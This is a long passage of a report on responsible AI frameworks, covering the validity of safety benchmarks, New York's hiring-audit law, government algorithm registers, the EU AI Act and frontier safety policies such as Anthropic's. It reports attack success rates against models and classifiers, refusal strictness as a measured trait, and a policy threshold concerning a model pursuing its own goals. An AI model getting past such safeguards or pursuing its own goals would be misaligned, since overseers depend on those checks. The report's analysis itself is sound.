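BetterBench excludes construct validity from its assessment because judging it would require experts in each subject. A benchmark could therefore get an excellent score for clear instructions and working code while measuring the wrong thing.

Yu and colleagues focused on safety benchmarks and found that 166 of the 210 relied mainly on pass rates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. They illustrate the problem with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. It therefore failed to refuse about seven times as often in the second category. But requests for sexual content were also far more common in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, at 5.93% compared with 0.05%. Multiplying each failure rate by how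 common the requests are gives

(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011 for self-harm

(1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090 for sexual content

so users would encounter the second kind of failure about 800 times as often. (The paper prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) This still doesn't show which failure matters more, since one bad answer to a suicidal person could do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories.

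All three audits ended with a new checklist for people who build benchmarks.

### Do safety scores just track capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) directly tested discriminant validity, meaning whether a model's safety score provides information that its scores in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge don't.

First they gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They rescaled the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

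They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings would give 1 and reversed rankings would give −1.

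| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions that contain the answer | Accuracy, as a comparison for the ambiguous questions | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes in paired sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
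| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.68 on average. By this standard, TruthfulQA is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem, including ETHICS, whose creation was led by one of them, Dan Hendrycks.

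If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, a developer could probably raise its score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when the developer then presents the higher score as progress on safety, taking credit for something that would have happened anyway. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on the BBQ questions that contain the answer, even though the benchmark's creators had included those only for comparison.

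But a high correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is wrong. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, and a hospital choosing a model needs true answers whether they result from safety work or from greater capability. The correlation also doesn't show that capability causes the higher score, because companies with more money can afford both bigger models and more safety work.

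A low correlation is even less informative, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that produced random scores would have no correlation with capability. CrowS-Pairs has a low correlation, but that doesn't help the lender whose chatbot sends older customers to their relatives. Because the estimate is based on only 26 models, the true correlation for CrowS-Pairs could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.6.

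### What newer studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and checked whether tests in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability tests generally did, but for bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection, the correlation between two tests in the same group was often close to zero or negative. The results were much the same for models from before and after October 2024.

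A test's design sometimes affected its results more than its subject did. BBQ's gender results were more like its race results than like another benchmark's gender results. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. A prejudiced model might pick the grandfather in the question about the grandfather and grandson, but so might a model that reasons badly. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, according to Desai and colleagues. Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models did somewhat worse on the ambiguous questions, so the meaning of a BBQ score may depend on which questions a developer includes.

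Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied eight safety benchmarks and 192 models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a method from exam design that estimates each model's standing and each question's properties together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model passes a question is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's level and *b* is the question's difficulty. A model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score.

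The labels on safety tests may be a poor guide to what the tests measure. That would explain why one of these two studies found that tests with the same label often give conflicting results, while the other found that safety tests duplicate one another. Two tests labelled "bias" may measure different things, and two with different labels may both mostly measure how readily a model refuses.

### Attempts to agree on a standard

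Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety at Stanford in November 2024 to make safety results comparable across models. It tests every model on the same five existing benchmarks, which cover six kinds of risk, and it began with 24 models. Developers can't pick their own tests, but one of the five benchmarks is BBQ, so HELM Safety has BBQ's problems too.

Most of the 2024 and 2025 models scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on the benchmark, and Stanford HAI suggests that the tests may no longer distinguish the leading ones.

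AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests AI systems' responses to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and grades each system on a five-point scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most systems earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. When testers tried to trick them into misbehaving, nearly every system did worse, some by a full grade or more. The second result would be very useful to buyers, but the trial version identified systems only by number. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes further work on images and AI agents.

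Attempts to consolidate benchmarks are now multiplying too. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines four public tests with one of its own (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Models score higher if they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The security startup Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks of its own, on which the newest models still get different scores. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

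It is unclear how much these scores affect decisions. Artificial Analysis says its index should help people choose a model, but publishing a score doesn't show that anyone chose differently because of it. None of the audits above examined a launch or purchase to see whether a score influenced it. Developers' release documents show only that some developers ran a test, and most leading developers report few responsible AI results that outsiders can compare.

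### Is variety better than an early standard?

One defence of having so many benchmarks is that safety has several parts, so good tests of it should disagree. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that needn't go together. A fairness test designed for hiring may also be useless for medical diagnosis. If regulators had made HELM Safety compulsory in 2024, companies might now be competing over the last few hundredths of a point on five ageing tests. Critics of mandatory depression questionnaires similarly argued that mandates can keep weak measures in use.

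This is a good argument for creating varied tests, but it holds only if people use them. Developers reported using just 14 of the 144 datasets, and relied most on two that audits have since questioned. The catalogue is also less varied than it looks, because so many new datasets reuse old questions.

When developers choose which results to publish, having many benchmarks also makes it easier for a mediocre model to look good. Suppose such a model has a 20% chance of looking good on each of ten imperfect, independent tests. The chance that it looks good on at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Its developer could then publish only the good results. With one compulsory test, the chance would be 20%.

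An outside body could choose a varied set of tests each year and require developers to publish every result, which would leave them less room to pick flattering ones. It could also drop tests that no longer distinguish between models or that mostly measure capability, so researchers could keep replacing bad tests.

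## Does making a framework compulsory close the gap?

Only a government can force a developer to publish test results it would rather keep private. Several governments have made responsible AI frameworks compulsory for employers, for their own departments or, in the EU, for companies that supply high-risk systems. These rules have led to more published documents. But they work badly when nobody can tell which organisations have to comply, and there is still very little evidence that they have changed the AI systems themselves.

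### How much governments carry out

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions. Local researchers looked for public evidence of what each government had done between November 2023 and September 2025 on 17 topics, such as children's rights, safety and public procurement. They identified 376 frameworks, including laws, strategies and guidelines. Around 200 were new since the first edition of the index in 2024. (One passage gives 197 and another 215, but about 76% are non-binding on either count.)

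According to the main text, 128 of the 135 governments have shown some commitment to responsible AI. A foundation president's foreword gives 126, but 128 is the better figure because it appears twice in the analysis itself. "Commitment" is a loose term here, since only 104 countries had adopted a framework and the other 24 presumably qualified through drafts or activities such as training courses.

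Each country gets a score out of 100, and the average is roughly 35. Policies and government activities make up 60% of the score, and the work of civil society organisations makes up 10%. The remaining 30% comes from general conditions, including the rule of law and the affordability of phones. Kosovo scored 0 for AI policy but got 18.59 overall, almost entirely from these general conditions.

The index also deducts up to 10% from countries whose governments have used AI in ways that seriously threaten people's rights. The Netherlands still came fifth even though it appears, from its published scores, to have received the full deduction. That requires documented uses in at least four categories. The deduction may partly reflect the country's openness, since it runs a public register of government algorithms, and misuse is easier to document where governments disclose more.

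The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether frameworks work. The share of frameworks that governments have acted on is more useful. Adams and colleagues treat each topic in each country as a separate case. Active frameworks covered about 960 cases, and the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of them.

| | Developed economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics covered, out of 17 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
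| Covered cases with a binding framework | 58% | 22% |
| Covered cases with evidence of implementation | 66% | 45% |
| Average score | 55 | 27 |

This pattern could arise because binding rules lead to more implementation, or because richer countries have more money and staff to carry out their policies, binding or not. A better test would compare binding and non-binding frameworks within the same country. The scores can't settle the question either, because the scoring method gives binding frameworks more points.

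The standard for implementation is also low. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, while only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. A government could count as implementing its fairness framework by holding a workshop. However, the researchers relied on public evidence, so they would have missed inspections that a regulator never announced.

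Binding rules became more common between the two editions, but the EU AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a country gained them. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems hadn't taken effect when data collection ended, and still haven't.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for researchers to study compliance. According to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, such as a program that scores CVs.

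DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties the law places on employers. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test its hiring tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and that they can ask for an alternative.

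The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, so women have an impact ratio of 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

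A good ratio can also be misleading. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. In an invented example of one way this could happen, an employer uses the same tool for warehouse and office jobs, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

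| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Office jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An audit of the combined figures would find no difference, even though white applicants for office jobs are twice as likely to pass.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

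In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice for candidates.

The figures suggest mass lawbreaking but don't prove it, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, an employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

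For example, an employer might base its decisions 40% on a software score, 35% on an interview and 25% on references. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the software still has nearly as much influence over who gets the job.

Employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how they decide. If 30 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that 60% had complied with the duty to publish, but if 300 did, the rate would be only 6%. Wright and colleagues conclude that lawmakers need to consider carefully how much discretion to give the organisations they regulate.

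Some employers may also have stopped using the tools, as the headline of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests. If so, the law affected hiring in a way that a count of audits would miss. Whether applicants benefited would depend on whether the people who replaced the software were less biased.

The law did produce some information that would otherwise probably have stayed private. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024, but they describe extensive difficulties in collecting them. If researchers looking for audits have trouble finding them, job applicants are unlikely to do better. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study of 391 employers, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that job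 seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

### The city rarely looked

DLA Piper puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $547,500. But if the city caught only one such employer in 1,000, the average penalty across all 1,000 would be about $550, which is probably less than an audit costs.

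In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These included issues with the auditor's independence, the data used and whether the results were properly posted, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

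The choice of companies is even more worrying than the missed problems. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on these audits, explain that the 32 companies came from lists of those that had published an audit. The city was therefore checking employers that had made some effort to comply, and would have missed any that used a covered tool but published nothing.

For everyone else, the department relied on complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it hadn't received a significant number (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer the complaint was about. Applicants would also have to know that software had scored them, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't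 tell them. We would therefore expect few complaints whether most employers comply or hardly any do.

Mayuga also gave a reasonable explanation for the weak enforcement. The department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and it received no new resources to enforce the law. It had consulted the city's technology office on the rules, but the Comptroller found that it didn't ask that office for help when judging possible violations.

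The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training and closer reviews of published audits, but it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, that the department has a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The department's expansion could fix its shortage of money and expertise, but employers can still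 decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them.

### Governments' own algorithms

Governments are even less willing to regulate themselves. Only 18% of the countries that Adams and colleagues assessed require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems, the lowest share for any of the 17 topics they covered. Canada and the UK are two of the better-known exceptions.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that rates a system's likely impact from level 1 to level 4. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. This is an important advantage over Local Law 144, which doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result.

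In April 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario released a list of 303 automated tools in use across the Canadian government. At the time, departments had published fewer than 30 of these assessments. Some of the tools without a published assessment may not have needed one, because the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, and it exempted older systems. But outsiders again had no easy way to tell which tools were exempt and which had been neglected.

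In November 2025 Canada launched a public AI register with more than 400 systems. A register entry takes much less work than an impact assessment, so the larger number doesn't show that departments had become more careful. But the register lets a journalist or member of parliament pick a system that affects people's benefits and ask why it has no assessment.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. It was voluntary when it began in 2021. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments, but in November *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement. New records appeared the following month, and by January 2025 there were 33, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee,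 which still considered progress too slow.

The timing suggests that embarrassment achieved more in two months than the mandate had in nine, although some departments may already have been preparing their records. Public pressure is easier to apply to the British government than to New York's employers, because the government has only a couple of dozen ministerial departments, all publicly known.

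A rising number of records is only weak evidence of better disclosure. New York City's annual report on its own algorithms listed more tools than ever in March 2026, a city spokesperson told City & State New York (2026). The increase could mean that agencies were reporting more fully or just using more AI. That August, a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

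### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU AI Act is much more ambitious than any of these schemes. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. If the lender from earlier sections operated in the EU, its loan-approval model would be high-risk, because the Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness.

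These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. The EU has postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but doesn't define what level is appropriate for a loan model. The standards are meant to turn such phrases into procedures that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check, but Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines.

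There is a good case for the delay. Without standards, the lender would have had to guess what regulators wanted, and might have paid lawyers to write a long justification instead of engineers to test the model. But the delay penalises companies that prepared on time, since they spent money while their competitors waited. If companies expect another postponement, they have less reason to start work now.

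The Act gives companies less freedom than Local Law 144 to declare themselves exempt. A supplier can conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it has to document its reasons, which a regulator can examine. It can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people. That would rule out most software that scores job applicants or borrowers, and changing the weight of an interview from 35% to 40% wouldn't make such software exempt.

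But most suppliers of listed systems will assess their own compliance. National regulators will need enough staff to check some of those assessments against the actual systems. Otherwise, they could repeat New York's mistake of reading only what companies choose to write.

### Investment or paperwork?

Laws seem to get companies' attention. In the McKinsey survey discussed earlier, organisations named the EU's data protection law and the AI Act as influences more often than NIST's voluntary framework, even though the Act's high-risk duties hadn't yet taken effect.

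These answers don't show what the companies invested in. A legal duty might lead a bank to hire engineers who test its models or a consultant who writes a 60-page file that nobody reads, and both count as investment in compliance. Local Law 144 created work for auditors, yet the Comptroller found potential problems even among the employers that had published audits. Neither of the academic studies measured whether hiring had become fairer.

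The design of the law affects which kind of spending it encourages. Canada's assessment at least ties a high score to extra safeguards, so an honest answer can change how a department uses a system. Under Local Law 144, an employer can comply fully without changing the tool, and publishing bad results gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Employers therefore have an incentive to find a reason the law doesn't cover them.

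Another approach is to give rights to the people affected, so that enforcement doesn't depend entirely on inspectors. Adams and colleagues describe a 2025 law in Uruguay that entitles people who work through digital platforms to a written explanation of automated decisions about their working conditions, including suspension and dismissal. It also guarantees their right to bargain collectively. A courier suspended by an algorithm knows about the suspension and can take the explanation to a union, whereas a job applicant in New York may never learn that software was involved. However, Adams and colleagues describe only the law's provisions, not how many platforms give useful explanations.

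New York could fix much of its problem cheaply by requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims to be exempt, why. The 373 employers without a posted audit would then have had to answer. The city could inspect a random sample of them, including some that claimed to use none, and estimate how many were breaking the law. Proving a written statement false would also be much easier than working out what an employer's silence means.

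The EU could find out whether its rules improve AI systems as well as paperwork, but it would have to start before December 2027. Independent testers could measure error rates in a sample of hiring and lending systems now, then test the same kinds of system again a year after the duties begin. They could compare the results with those of similar systems sold only outside the EU, although some suppliers will probably improve those systems too. Without the first measurements, it will be very hard to tell later what the law changed.

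## Which frameworks affected deployment, and what set them apart?

Outsiders can trace a few frameworks from publication into laws, software or contracts: the OECD AI Principles, model cards, the management frameworks from NIST and ISO, and frontier safety frameworks. Of these, only frontier safety frameworks have a well-documented link to how a company released a particular model. But Anthropic, whose policy has the longest public record, loosened some of its strictest rules shortly before they might have applied.

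### The OECD principles spread as a definition

Lawmakers have borrowed the OECD's definition of AI more directly than its five values. That definition, published with the 2019 principles, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The US Congress used nearly the same wording in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also directed NIST to write its risk framework.

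The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, covered software built with any technique on an attached list. The final Act dropped the list and closely follows a definition of AI that the OECD revised in November 2023, including the phrase "for explicit or implicit objectives". That phrase also appears in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models.

A definition affects deployment because it determines which systems a law covers. Under the EU's version, an AI system has to infer how to produce its outputs. If the lender from earlier sections scores applicants with rules that its staff wrote by hand, the AI Act probably doesn't apply. If software learned the rules from past loans, the Act probably does apply, and the lender's supplier will have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. This influence comes from one sentence defining AI. No comparable link can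 be traced from the OECD's fairness principle to a change in any product.

California's legislature endorsed the 2017 Asilomar principles in a 2018 resolution that imposed no duties. The principles don't define AI, so lawmakers had no definition to copy from them.

### Model cards became part of a release

Hugging Face displays a model's card on the model's main page, and its software can draft one automatically. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model cards paper, joined the company in 2021. Large developers adapted the idea into "system cards", which also cover the safeguards around a model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and such documents now accompany most major releases. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain facts when they release one, and lets them do so in a model card or system card.

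Datasheets for datasets appeared in the same year as model cards, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru worked on both. A datasheet has more than 50 questions. Gebru and her colleagues advised against automating the answers because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on how they had collected the data. Leading developers rarely publish a full datasheet for their training data.

The platform seems to have mattered more than how short or convenient the template was. On Hugging Face, which supports both types of document, the difference in adoption mostly disappears. In the counts described earlier, datasets were somewhat more likely than models to have a card, although many of the dataset cards were empty. Developers facing copyright lawsuits also have a reason to withhold details about their data, which a better template would not remove.

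### NIST and ISO gained force from laws and customers

NIST's framework is voluntary, but some states gave companies a legal reason to use it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. Companies could demonstrate this with a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LawFuel names ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative.

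That provision never took effect. Colorado postponed the Act until June 2026, and the governor signed its repeal on 14 May, after votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The replacement focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

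Texas, by contrast, offers companies a defence under its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026. To qualify, a company must discover its own violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), published in May, cites the Texas law as one reason for companies to adapt the programmes they had built for Colorado rather than discard them. Some of those programmes may therefore still be in use even though the Colorado law they were built for never took effect, but nobody has counted them.

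Federal support has been less stable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI drew on NIST's framework, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 depends less on legislators because companies can get certified and show the certificate to customers. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. A buyer who can't inspect a supplier's models can at least ask for the certificate, and Microsoft requires one from some suppliers whose AI it considers sensitive. But certification doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation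 manages itself rather than the harm to people that the Act addresses.

The EU's early rival to NIST's framework was the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that the European Commission's expert group published in July 2020, based on the group's 2019 guidelines. More than 350 organisations had taken part in the pilot. But the group's mandate ended that same month, leaving nobody responsible for revising the list, and the Commission turned to the AI Act. NIST, by contrast, is a permanent agency acting on an instruction from Congress. It added an online playbook to its framework and, in 2024, guidance on generative AI.

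### How frontier safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, helped develop the idea behind these frameworks in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of its collaborators, says the main goal is to create "forcing functions". If a company has written that a model with a certain dangerous ability is unsafe without certain protections, staff have a reason to finish those protections before the model arrives.

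Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first such framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The number of signatories later rose to 20. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such a framework by early 2026, including Anthropic, so at least eight signatories had apparently not adopted one.

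These promises then became part of the law. In July 2025 the EU released a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires a written framework. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. California went further with SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

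The California law still lets each company write most of its own rules. A developer that promises ten safety tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises five and runs all five has complied, even though it did less testing. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, which leaves it freer to change its voluntary policy.

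### The safeguards Anthropic activated in 2025

The best evidence that one of these frameworks affected a release comes from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all the company's earlier models had used ASL-2. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could substantially help people with some technical knowledge make chemical or biological weapons.

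Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy also required stronger safeguards if it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anyone who wanted weaker safeguards therefore had to show that the model was far enough below it. If the policy had instead required proof of danger, a team with a launch date could have waited for that proof before strengthening the safeguards.

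The safeguards were better security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan questions and answers for dangerous content and block it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that work on both began before any model needed them, in anticipation of future releases. The forcing function was meant to encourage this kind of early preparation.

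In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers cut the success rate of automated attempts to trick an earlier model from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers blocked very few additional harmless requests, but increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. A company would have preferred to avoid the extra computing, which makes it more likely that the policy had some influence.

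In its post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards. This is the company's own assessment, and we don't know what it would have done without the policy. OpenAI introduced similar protections for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also as a precaution and also citing its own framework. Either both frameworks worked, or two companies with similar models and fears would have built classifiers anyway. The written rules probably affected when the companies built safeguards more than whether they built them, because researchers at both were already worried about biological weapons.

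There is no sign that the policy delayed Opus 4, but Anthropic changed the policy eight days before the release. Until then, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect the weights from were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been a sensible correction, but it deserves suspicion because it made the standard easier to meet just before the standard applied.

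*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post from the time of the release, made a related complaint. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training a model at ASL-3, but it had since dropped this promise. A commenter asked whether the company had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The question is fair, and the answer depends on a determination that only the company can make.

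The log also has evidence of ordinary use. After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some tests had skipped basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best one, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies publish anything similar about their responsible AI policies.

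### The rewrites

Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped this language and split the old commitments into things Anthropic would do regardless of what its competitors did and things it thought the whole industry should do.

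Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if a careful company pauses, it could lose its lead to a careless one, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

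Williams and Freund add that under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. They were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025.

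They were particularly concerned that Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause, because this makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This effect of the policy is on disclosure rather than deployment.

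### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version, 2.2, had two. A model would have met the lower one if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of progress, at which point Anthropic would also have needed enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights.

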